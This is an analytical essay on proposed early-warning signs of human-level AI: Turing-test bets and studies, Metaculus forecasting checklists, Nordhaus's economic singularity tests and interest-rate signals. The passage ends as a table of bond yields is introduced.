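Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950, adapting it from a parlour game in which players try to work out the gender of hidden contestants. In his version, judges exchange typed messages with people and computers, all trying to seem human. The test looked like a more reliable warning sign than chess because conversation can cover any subject. A judge who suspects that a program knows only chess can ask about poetry, arithmetic or a quarrel with a neighbour. To keep up, the program would seem to need most of the abilities people use in ordinary conversation, including common sense and some idea of what the other person is thinking.

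Kurzweil (2002) wrote in *A wager on the Turing test* that a computer "is considered to have demonstrated human-level intelligence" if the judges cannot reliably pick it out. On this view, a pass would mean that human-level AI had already arrived, so it would give no advance warning. Others were more cautious, including the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who treated limited versions of the test as early signs. Turing did not specify how long the questioning should last or how skilled the judges should be, so the test's difficulty depends heavily on who runs it.

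### The bet between Kapor and Kurzweil

In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the winner's chosen charity. Kurzweil had expected the hardware of an ordinary computer to match the brain by 2019, which left ten years for the software. He thought that reverse-engineering the brain would let programs think like people, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor wrote that he could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, because that depends on recalling facts, but he doubted that one could match human imagination.

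Because Turing had left so much open, the two men wrote detailed rules. A committee of three, with one member from each side and one neutral member, appoints three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the foils by text for two hours. This makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours for one trial, and a full session has at least three trials. All the candidates may invent a life history. The computer must meet two conditions:

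- At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

Kurzweil had an early chance to claim the money. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Integral Options' *Kurzweil Does Not Accept Victory* (2014) recounts that he refused to treat this as a win. He published a transcript of a conversation with the chatbot to show its weaknesses, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

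The bet was still open in December 2026, with no public report of a session under its rules. The rules provide for a final session in 2029. Either man, or the committee's third member, can call one earlier but must then find the money for it, so the delay is poor evidence that AI would fail. In September 2025, forecasters on the public prediction site Metaculus gave an 85% chance that an AI would succeed in time (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020).

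### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

The best evidence on how current AI does on the Turing test comes from Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The first results, from March 2025, covered 1,023 of these games. The interrogators were either undergraduates at the University of California San Diego or people paid to take part online. The study later appeared in a scientific journal, and nearly 500 people took part across its experiments, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

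The researchers tested two leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with and without a "persona" instruction, which told the model to play a specific human character and write in that character's style. For comparison, they also tested OpenAI's older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The percentages show how often interrogators chose the system over the real person as the human.

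| System | With persona instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |

A perfect copy of a person would score 50%, because interrogators could only guess. LLaMa's 56% was not significantly different from that. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real people. More exact imitation could not explain this, so GPT-4.5 must have fitted their idea of a person better than actual people did.

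The persona instruction doubled GPT-4.5's score without teaching it any new facts or making it better at reasoning. Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as people do, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" instead of intelligence. Interrogators also relied heavily on small talk and on questions about feelings and experiences, which reveal little about how well a model reasons. People wrote the persona instruction, so the models didn't work out for themselves how to seem human.

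ELIZA's score counts even more against the idea that a short Turing test measures intelligence. ELIZA scored almost the same as GPT-4o, though GPT-4o could write essays and computer programs and ELIZA mostly turns the user's own words into questions. If everyone who misjudged ELIZA was guessing, then about 46% of interrogators were guessing, because half of all guesses are right. Some may instead have thought ELIZA was too unlike a modern chatbot to be one. Either way, five minutes with an ordinary interrogator is not a demanding test.

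The test can miss a capable model as well as raise a false alarm, because the result depends heavily on how the model is instructed or trained. Interrogators usually identified GPT-4.5 as an AI when it was not told to adopt a persona, and a developer could make any model fail by training it to admit that it is an AI.

None of this settles the bet, whose rules are much harsher.

| | Jones and Bergen | Kapor and Kurzweil |
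|---|---|---|
| Judges | Students and paid online participants | Three people whom a committee appoints |
| Candidates | One person and one AI system | Three people and one computer |
| Conversation | Five minutes, with both at once | Two hours with each |
| Standard for a pass | Interrogators pick the AI at least as often as the person | Two of three judges say it is human, and it ranks level with or above two of the three people |

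The persona instruction would probably be legal under the bet, since the rules allow any kind of software and any invented biography. The length of the conversation is the larger obstacle. The bet requires two hours, whereas Jones and Bergen's interrogators had five minutes to divide between two partners. In two hours, a judge can return to an earlier answer, or teach the candidate something and check later whether it has understood. Jones and Bergen also ran a replication with 15-minute conversations, and UC San Diego reports that models could still pass as human. This makes the original result less likely to depend on haste, but 15 minutes is still an eighth of the time the bet requires.

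A larger, later study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), ran 72,191 tests on 37 AI systems. Its six tasks included conversation, captioning images, associating words and estimating colours. The gap between AI and people was narrowing, which suggests that AI's ability to imitate people does not depend on one clever instruction. The tests still measure imitation, though, so a system does well at estimating colours by matching people's mistakes as well as their successes.

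The five-minute pass was a misleading sign that human-level intelligence had arrived. GPT-5, which OpenAI released later, still scored far below a well-educated adult under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. The two-hour test will not be decided until the end of 2029.

### A checklist for "weakly general" AI

One remedy for a test that is too easy to pass in one particular way is to require several unrelated feats from the same machine. Metaculus did this in January 2020, with Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Its resolution criteria, the written rules that decide when the forecast comes true, name four tasks that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

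- **A Turing test.** The system must reliably pass the kind of test that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a former annual contest for chatbots. The silver award was for passing as human in text alone.
- **Winograd schemas.** These are sentences whose pronouns need common sense. In "The lorry could not pass under the bridge because it was too low", "it" is the bridge, but if "low" becomes "tall" then "it" is the lorry. The system must get at least 90% right on a robust set, such as one called Winogrande.
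- **SAT mathematics.** Using only images of the exam pages, the system must do as well as a student at the 75th percentile. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- ***Montezuma's Revenge*.** The system must learn this Atari game from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, in February 2026 counted three of the four as done, with only the Atari game left. He credited GPT-3 (2020) with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 (2023) with the SAT and GPT-4.5 (2025) with the Turing test.

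| Task | System that Mollick credits | Problem with counting it |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | GPT-4.5 (2025) | The conversations were short, and the model needed a persona |
| Winograd schemas | GPT-3 (2020) | It fell short of 90% on Winogrande |
| SAT mathematics | GPT-4 (2023) | Outsiders cannot check how many exams were in its training data |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | None by February 2026 | Programs built for Atari games cannot do the other tasks |

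Mollick's date for the Winograd schemas looks too early. In 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original schemas and about 78% on Winogrande. In 2023, it reported about 88% on Winogrande for GPT-4, still slightly below the threshold.

The SAT item limits which exams can be in the training data, because a model that has seen the questions could answer from memory. This raises a different problem: even if a model is plainly good enough at school mathematics, nobody outside the company may be able to show that it met the limit. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, mostly from the internet, and companies seldom publish a full list of what is in them.

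Specialised programs made progress on *Montezuma's Revenge* long before any language model could hold a good conversation. The game is hard for a program that learns by trial and error because it rarely awards points. In 2016 Google's DeepMind got around this by also rewarding its program for exploring, as The Verge Today's *Watch Google’s AI master the infamously difficult Atari game Montezuma’s Revenge* describes. By 2020 DeepMind had Agent57, which learned to play a range of Atari games. whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that Agent57 and GPT-3 together met the spirit of the question that year.

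The question's wording rules this out because it requires one unified system to do everything. Mollick also gives his three credits to three different models, although a newer model can usually do what its predecessors did. The rule is strict, but without it the question wouldn't test generality, because a chess computer, a calculator and a chatbot could together count as "general".

The forecasts for this question have moved a great deal. The Decoder reported that the median had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. In July 2025 the median was May 2027, and in June 2026 Metaculus showed June 2028. By July 2026 the question was still open, and Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027, with half of the forecast probability between September 2026 and November 2029.

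It is hard to tell what these movements mean, because some forecasters may be predicting the four tasks and others their own idea of AGI, and the tasks are a poor match for most such ideas. The checklist could still turn out to be a false alarm, since the tasks are all short compared with a job and a system could pass all four without being able to run a project for a month. It could also turn out to be a miss, if a system transformed the economy before anyone had made it play an Atari game.

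### Sixteen months from the silver test to AGI

Metaculus also asked how many years would pass between the "silver" Turing test and AGI. The forecasts are unusually useful for scoring because they give the expected lead time. In October 2025 the median was 1.33 years, with a range from 1.07 to 2.84, but only 41 people had made a forecast. These figures appear alongside Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022).

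If we count from Jones and Bergen's first results at the end of March 2025, the forecast's median date is the end of July 2026, and its range runs from late April 2026 to about the start of February 2028. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, about five weeks after the median date. Greg Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" and said that people looking back might date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* reports that AI experts questioned the claim. If Brockman is right, the forecast was remarkably good.

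The 1.33-year forecast looks worse by Metaculus' own standard. The site's stricter question about the first general AI system was still open in July 2026, with a median of November 2030. That would be more than five and a half years after Jones and Bergen's results, about four times as long as forecast and well outside the forecast's range.

The starting point is also open to dispute. In Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, 791 forecasters put the chance at 60% before the question closed, but it is a matter of judgement whether five-minute conversations are enough. If they are not, the forecast period has not yet begun. The forecasters clearly saw a large difference between an easy test and a hard one, since in October 2025 their median date for a long test with well-informed, adversarial judges was May 2029. The verdict on the 1.33-year forecast is therefore undecided,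 because it depends on how AGI and a pass are defined.

### Moved goalposts or bad tests

AI has done several things that people once thought would require a humanlike mind, and each time most observers have concluded that the AI did not have one. A common explanation is that people raise the standard once a machine meets it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever machines acquire an ability that had seemed uniquely human, we reclassify it as merely mechanical to keep humanity special.

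The quiet response to GPT-4.5 passing the Turing test supports this. The test had been the best-known standard for machine intelligence for 75 years, but, according to Scientific American, the pass barely made the news. The article also mentions a friend of the writer who thinks most people from 1995 would call today's AI humanlike or even superhuman. He may well be right about their first impressions, but they might change their minds after a month of using it.

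After GPT-6 Astra came out, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accused the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus of shifting the debate. Marcus had helped develop the ten-ability definition of AGI, but according to Forrester, he then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. Marcus, like the AGI Society, had objected that the announcement of AGI came with "no evidence and no definitions", and that objection can be fair even if Forrester's criticism is too.

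The other explanation is that the tests never measured what people said they did. Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else. In the Turing test, ELIZA matched GPT-4o, and changing GPT-4.5's persona doubled its score. These measured results are stronger evidence than a guess about people's motives.

Some people also set a strict standard in advance, which is hard to explain as moving the goalposts. Kapor discounted a perfect SAT score in 2002, two decades before GPT-4. Kurzweil, who stood to win by accepting a weak standard, rejected the 2014 chatbot and has continued to require two-hour interviews.

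The second explanation fits chess and the five-minute Turing test better. Before 1997 it was reasonable to suspect that a machine would need general intelligence to become chess champion. Deep Blue won without it, so it was right to stop treating chess as a sign. The accusation of moving the goalposts is more serious when someone abandons a definition of AGI without showing what was wrong with it.

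OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", but none of the tests in this section measures paid work. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend partly on when AGI arrives. Under the agreement the two companies revised in October 2025, a panel of experts must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI.

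## William Nordhaus's economic tests for a singularity

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won a Nobel prize in 2018 for his work on climate change, looked for signs of a singularity in the national accounts. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015), he defined the singularity as when economic growth passes 20% a year. An economy growing that fast doubles in less than four years. His data came from the US economy, which has grown by about 3% a year since the Second World War.

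Nordhaus proposed several tests and hoped they would be used to track over time whether a singularity was approaching. Nordhaus (2017), a revision under the same title, replaced two of the tests, and an economics journal published the paper as Nordhaus (2021). In the published introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, he tentatively concludes that the singularity is not near and adds that the tests "can give early warning signs of its occurrence".

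### Labour and information capital

The price of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but overall economic growth did not speed up. Nordhaus argues that this is because production needs more than information. People still have to grow food, move goods and look after patients. Making computers cheaper eventually adds almost nothing to growth if they cannot take over that work, but growth accelerates if they can.

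His model has two inputs, labour and information capital, meaning computers, software and other equipment that improves with information technology. Producers invest a fixed share of output in more capital. For his estimates he used a standard production function, which in its simplest form is:

*Y* = [*a*(*AK*)ʳ + (1 − *a*)*L*ʳ]¹ᐟʳ

- *Y* is output.
- *K* is the stock of information capital and *A* is the productivity of each unit, so *AK* is "effective" capital.
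- *L* is the amount of labour.
- *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital in production.
- *r* equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

The elasticity measures how readily producers switch from one input to the other. Suppose capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. With an elasticity of 1.25, producers use about 1.25% more capital per worker, so they spend a larger share of their budget on it. With an elasticity of 0.8, they use only about 0.8% more, so capital's share of the budget shrinks. When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula takes a different form and the shares never change.

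A small simulation shows how much depends on this number. In it, labour is fixed, each unit of capital becomes 10% more productive every year, producers invest a quarter of output, and 5% of the capital stock wears out annually. At the start, the stock equals three years of output and capital earns 25% of income. Because labour is fixed, output grows at capital's share of income multiplied by the growth rate of effective capital, which includes the productivity gains. In year 0 the stock grows by 3.3% and effective capital by 13.3%, so output grows by a quarter of 13.3%, or 3.3%.

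| Year | Capital's share (σ = 1.25) | Output growth (σ = 1.25) | Capital's share (σ = 0.8) | Output growth (σ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 3.3% | 25% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 37% | 5.2% | 15% | 1.9% |
| 40 | 52% | 8.8% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 60 | 70% | 17% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 80 | 90% | 42% | 3% | 0.3% |

Technology improves at the same rate in both cases. In the first, growth accelerates because better computers raise capital's share of income and higher output pays for more computers. By year 60, effective capital is growing by 24% a year and earns 70% of income, so output grows by 17%. In the second, improvements in computing add less and less to output, and labour limits growth. With an elasticity of exactly 1, growth would stay at 3.3% indefinitely.

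Nordhaus's own simulation also used 10% annual improvement and an elasticity of 1.25, and growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages rose too, by 200% a year in year 80. Workers' share of income shrank toward zero, but total income grew so fast that they still became much richer.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) says the acceleration occurs because societies can increase the number of computers per person but not the number of brains. It lists physical obstacles, including energy supply, electricity grids, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation, and notes that output cannot become infinite. Nordhaus thought efficiency could overcome such limits because the energy needed for a computation had fallen about ten-trillion-fold since the 1940s computer ENIAC, though that argument works better for computation than for food or steel.

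### The tests and their dates

Nordhaus first checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that were quickly becoming cheaper. Using US data on 89 kinds of consumption since 1929, he found that the share of spending on the goods with the fastest price declines fell slightly. This reduced consumption growth by about 0.1% a year. Even a shift towards those goods would not have produced a singularity in his model, because growth could not exceed productivity growth in the fastest-improving industry.

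The table lists his other tests, which concern production, as they appeared in the 2017 revision. Total factor productivity is output relative to labour and capital combined.

| Test | US data | Result | Implied wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Earlier studies, and his own estimates for 1948–2014 | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth rising | Total factor productivity, 1890–2014 | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | – |
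| Capital's share of income rising | Income other than pay, 1948–2015 | Positive: up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | About 100 years |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Private capital and business output since 1960 | Negative: the ratio fell slowly | – |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Private assets, 1960–2012 | Positive, but slow | Over 100 years |
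| Hidden gains showing up outside the computer industry | Productivity by industry, 1987–2014 | Negative | – |

People quote different totals for these tests because Nordhaus changed the list. The 2015 paper has six production tests and the consumption test, and five of the seven were negative. Two of those five tested whether capital goods were becoming cheaper at an increasing rate and whether wage growth was accelerating. In 2017 he replaced them with tests of elasticity and hidden gains. The elasticity test was ambiguous, so four of the six production tests were "negative or ambiguous". The same two tests were positive in both versions.

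The elasticity matters most in the model, but economists disagree about its value. Nordhaus cites a survey by Robert Chirinko that supported a value below 1, a global estimate of about 1.25 by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, and a figure of 0.7 for US manufacturing by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. His own estimate for 1948–2014 was 1.08 if he assumed that technology favoured neither input, and 0.66 if he allowed for a steady bias towards one. In the simulation, a difference of that size is enough to change the outcome from explosive growth to stagnation.

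The elasticity could also change. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which growth runs away even if capital and labour are poor substitutes at first. Machines learn from accumulated data until they can do each task without a person, and capital then substitutes easily for labour. If this is right, an elasticity estimated from twentieth-century data is a poor guide to an economy with capable AI.

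To estimate when a singularity might occur, Nordhaus used a threshold from his simulation, where growth passed 20% when capital's share of income passed 80%. Capital's share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take twenty years. That is about 85 years after his data end, though his summary table rounds the figure to 100. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of all capital. In 2012, information-processing equipment made up 3.7% of private assets, and intellectual property, including software, made up another 6.4%.

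It is strange to extrapolate in a straight line when the process accelerates in Nordhaus's own model. In the simulation above, capital's share rises by about 0.6 percentage points a year over the first twenty years. Extending that trend from year 20 would put the share at 80% in about year 96, but it reaches 80% around year 70. The error would be larger if the economy had switched partway from a low elasticity to a high one.

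In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson counted four of the six production tests in the 2015 results as rejected, with the data moving in the opposite direction to the model's prediction. He read the other two as implying a wait of a century or more. He also said the best estimates put the elasticity below 1, a firmer conclusion than Nordhaus drew. Hanson did not take this as proof that no singularity could occur. He called the paper a good standard for future work and asked whether anyone had a simple economic model of a singularity that fitted the data better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that in Hanson's own 2001 model, explosive growth became highly plausible if machines could substitute for labour.

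People weighed Nordhaus's results differently in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of his paper. One participant thought such economic arguments would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50% but still leave a meaningful chance of one soon. The participant also objected that Nordhaus had used fairly short-term data and strong assumptions about how technology changes. Economic growth had been relatively stagnant for about forty years, and such periods tend to persist, so the participant thought this alone could justify expecting a delay of 20 to 40 years.

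### The same tests in 2026

Output per hour in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). A single quarter is a noisy measure. Productivity rose 2.1% over the full year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so its annual growth rate must have averaged only about 1.6% in the three previous quarters. Manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of 0.3% in the third quarter.

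Productivity growth of 2.1% is better than in a typical year of the 2010s but close to the average since 1947. At that rate, output per hour takes 33 years to double. These figures measure output per hour of work, which rises when firms buy more equipment for each worker, whereas Nordhaus's long series adjusts for equipment. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) describes steady productivity growth since the pandemic alongside weak hiring. The result of this test has improved since 2021 but is still not positive, because Nordhaus's test requires growth to keep rising.

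The change in capital's share is more striking. *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that workers' pay fell to 52.9% of the value of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share in a series that begins in 1947. The remaining 47.1% went to everyone else. If that share rises by 0.47 points a year, as Nordhaus assumed, it will reach 80% in 70 years, or about 2096. This date is rough because he based that rate on the whole economy rather than on business alone. Still, the lowest labour share on record shifts his forecast by only about four years.

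It is also unclear how much of the decline AI has caused. Nordhaus had already warned that measurement problems and housing might explain much of the earlier rise in capital's share. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which adds AI to a model of the economy and climate, reports that direct evidence of AI shifting income towards capital "remains scarce".

Investment in computing has surged. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software, about 4% of the US economy, accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. The percentage looks larger because growth was slow, and part of the money was spent on imported equipment. A surge in spending takes years to change the make-up of the capital stock, which is mostly buildings and ordinary machinery. The test was already positive in Nordhaus's paper, and the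 investment boom moves the measure further in the same direction.

Prices of information goods have moved in both directions. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell about 280-fold in less than two years. But memory chips became much more expensive from late 2025, as data centres competed for them. Nordhaus's 2015 price test covered all capital, whose price relative to wages had fallen by 1.5% a year in the 1990s and by 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012. If information capital makes up a tenth of all capital and its price falls by 20% while other capital prices stay the same, the price of capital as a whole falls by only 2%. A large fall in the price of AI can therefore have little effect on this test.

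None of these tests has clearly changed result since 2021. The two that were positive still are, and of the rest, productivity growth is the closest to turning positive. We would expect a record-low labour share if the elasticity were above 1 and capital were becoming cheaper, but changes in bargaining power or the mix of industries could also have produced it.

### Why AI can improve faster than the economy

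By December 2026 only a quarter of American businesses were using AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share was above 60%. If the businesses using AI produce a quarter of output and AI has made their workers 10% more productive, national output per hour would be 2.5% higher. That is about 0.6 percentage points a year over the four years since ChatGPT appeared, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary period of faster productivity growth.

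Gains can also shrink inside businesses that use AI. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. Besides coding, a program needs design, review and testing, and it needs people who want to use it.

Simple arithmetic can reproduce a gap of this size. If coding makes up 36% of the work in a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase), coding time falls to 13% of the original total. The other 64% is unchanged, so a release takes 77% as much work as before and the same team can produce 30% more releases. Even if coding became instantaneous, the team could produce only 56% more, which illustrates a low elasticity within one firm.

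Nordhaus made a similar point with the example of pilots. Labour productivity doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, but it has no limit when the aircraft needs none. An AI that can do almost all of a job may therefore have much less effect than one that can do all of it. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but he expected only a steady rise in productivity. Nordhaus thought the two predictions were inconsistent, since productivity would accelerate greatly if machines could do everything.

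Measurement errors may explain some of the gap. Statisticians struggle to value services that are free or products whose quality changes quickly. Nordhaus argued that if official figures missed improvements in the computers that airlines buy, for example, airlines' measured productivity would jump because they would seem to produce more from the same inputs. He found no general acceleration of this kind. Only the computer and electronics industry stood out, with productivity growth of 8% a year.

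This method cannot detect benefits that go straight to consumers, and Nordhaus made an arithmetic error in estimating them. He put consumers' spending on information technology at about 2.5% of GDP and assumed that official figures understated its productivity growth by 10% a year. In both the 2015 and 2017 versions, he concluded that national productivity growth would be understated by 0.025% a year, but the correct figure is 0.25%, a quarter of the growth rate he measured for 2000–14. His 2015 estimate of the value of free personal internet use contains a similar error. He gave $135 billion a year, but his stated assumptions give about $400 billion. Neither correction brings economic growth close to 20%, but both make it more plausible that a useful technology could fail to show up in official figures.

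### Four-year and one-year doublings

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a simpler economic sign in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. World output currently grows by about 3% a year, so it takes 23 years to double. A four-year doubling, which Christiano treated as a warning, requires growth of about 19% a year, almost exactly the rate at which Nordhaus would declare a singularity.

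If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the four-year doubling would be followed by a two-year one and then a one-year one. The one-year doubling would start six years after the four-year doubling started. People could confirm the four-year doubling only when it ended, with two years left before the one-year doubling began, though they would see faster growth earlier. Neither a four-year nor a one-year doubling had occurred by December 2026, so Christiano's prediction remains undecided.

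Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that any such sign could come too late. He was concerned with the point of no return, after which people who want to reduce AI risks can no longer do much about them. An AI system might become very good at research, hacking or persuasion and shift the balance of power before most businesses had reorganised around it, in which case output would accelerate only later, if at all.

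Evidence since 2020 shows that AI's abilities can run far ahead of economic output, which supports one part of Kokotajlo's argument. AI has gone from writing passable paragraphs to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis, in a proof that the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified in November 2026. Over the same period, American productivity growth has stayed close to its long-run average. But Kokotajlo's argument also depends on a point of no return coming before output accelerates, which this evidence does not show.

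Economists can reply that a technology is transformative because of its effect on output, or something close to it. Nordhaus complained that writing about the singularity focused on measures like computing speed and storage rather than on how much people value the resulting goods and services. The fall in the price of arithmetic since the nineteenth century illustrates his point. It put "lightning calculators", people who could add columns of figures very quickly, out of work, and computation eventually became millions of billions of times faster and cheaper. Anyone judging by arithmetic alone would have repeatedly announced an economic revolution.

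The reply is strong against people who treat any impressive result as a transformation, but it has two weaknesses. One is that Nordhaus's threshold is far more demanding than Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution. According to *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, that revolution raised productivity growth from about 2% to 5% *per decade* between 1760 and 1840, so someone waiting for growth of 20% a year would have missed it.

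The tests could also miss AI that transforms the world through surveillance or weapons, which need not add much to output. Nordhaus took this possibility seriously and applied one of his tests to the US military. He found that pay had taken a slightly rising share of defence spending over two decades, so machines were not yet replacing soldiers on any significant scale. He also expected that people would have time to think about how society should adapt as a singularity approached.

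Whether there would be time depends on how the singularity arrived. In the simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, growth reaches 5% about 44 years before it reaches 20%, and capital's share rises throughout. If the economy had been near the end of such a path, Nordhaus's tests would almost certainly have been positive. Their mostly negative results were therefore good evidence against a gradual singularity in the following decade, and no singularity followed. The tests also correctly showed that AI had not yet changed the economy very much.

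Nordhaus's tests are much weaker evidence against a sudden change than against a gradual one. If AI systems learned to replace people across most kinds of work within a few years, earlier data would look the same as if no such change were coming. The date of 2100 assumes that this will not happen, and anyone who read it as a forecast of AI capabilities was badly misled. An indicator based on expectations, such as bond prices, might move earlier, because investors do not have to wait for businesses to reorganise.

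## Interest rates as the market's warning

In January 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that long-term real interest rates (what lenders earn after inflation) would be high if investors thought transformative AI was near. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information. Rates were low, so the economists concluded that investors either expected a long wait or were making an enormous mistake.

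### Two reasons to stop saving

People have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in a few years or expect to die by then. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so real interest rates rise. The real rate is therefore an unusual indicator, since it should go up whether AI enriches everyone or kills them. Share prices are harder to interpret because extinction would make shares worthless.

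The standard formula, known as the Ramsey rule, is:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

- *r* is the real interest rate over some period.
- *ρ* (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future, out of impatience or because they may not live to see it.
- *σ* (sigma) is how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a mixture of lean and rich years. It has nothing to do with the σ in Nordhaus's model.
- *g* is the growth rate that people expect.

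Chow and colleagues set *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1. The real rate is then 3% if everyone is certain of 2% growth, and 31% if everyone is certain of 30% growth.

Nobody is certain that growth will reach 30%, and a chance of it raises long-term interest rates much less than one might guess. Suppose lenders see a 20% chance that growth jumps to 30% at once and stays there for thirty years, and otherwise expect 2%. The probability-weighted average of the interest rates in the two cases would be 8.6%, but the thirty-year rate works out at only about 3.7%. After thirty years of 30% growth, people would be thousands of times richer, and an extra dollar would mean almost nothing to them. Lenders therefore care about repayment only if growth stays slow. They want roughly the extra interest they would charge for a 20% risk of never being repaid, which is three-quarters of a percentage point a year over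 thirty years.

The same reasoning explains the results of the fuller model in the 2023 post. In that model, transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year, and when it arrives, it causes extinction with a probability of 15% and 30% growth otherwise.

| What investors believe in January 2023 | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 | 0.5 points |
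| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% chance by 2043, close to Cotra's revised forecast of 2022 | About 3 points |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 points |

The predicted rise in interest rates is always close to the average yearly probability of transformative AI. Whether the AI causes extinction makes little difference. With Cotra's dates for its arrival, increasing the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% raises the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

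### What low rates implied in 2023

Britain sold a 50-year inflation-protected bond in autumn 2021 at a yield of −2.4%. (A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it to the end.) The 30-year real yield on US government bonds ended 2022 at 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that financial markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years, and were probably not giving it high odds even within thirty to fifty.

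To show that real rates predict growth, they plotted the yields of inflation-protected bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada against economic growth over the following ten years or more. Higher yields generally came before faster growth. They ran no formal tests, and acknowledged that the periods overlap and that the four economies tend to move together. Their fitted line predicted growth of 2.6% a year for the United States, where the ten-year yield was 1.6%, and 0.7% for Britain, where it was −0.2%. They later expanded the post into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Its 2026 version also reports a positive relationship across countries, although several earlier studies, using shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a modest or negative one.

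The evidence that fear of extinction would raise interest rates is thinner, because nobody has a record of how the risk of extinction has changed. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings fit the theory that people invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner. But they concern risks to individuals, and people may well save more if they expect a disaster they hope to survive.

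### The rise since 2023

Yields have risen a good deal since then. The monthly averages below come from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. The early peak is from Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026), and the last two figures are from investment commentator David Kotok's *The Scott Bessent Trade* and its sequel (both 2026).

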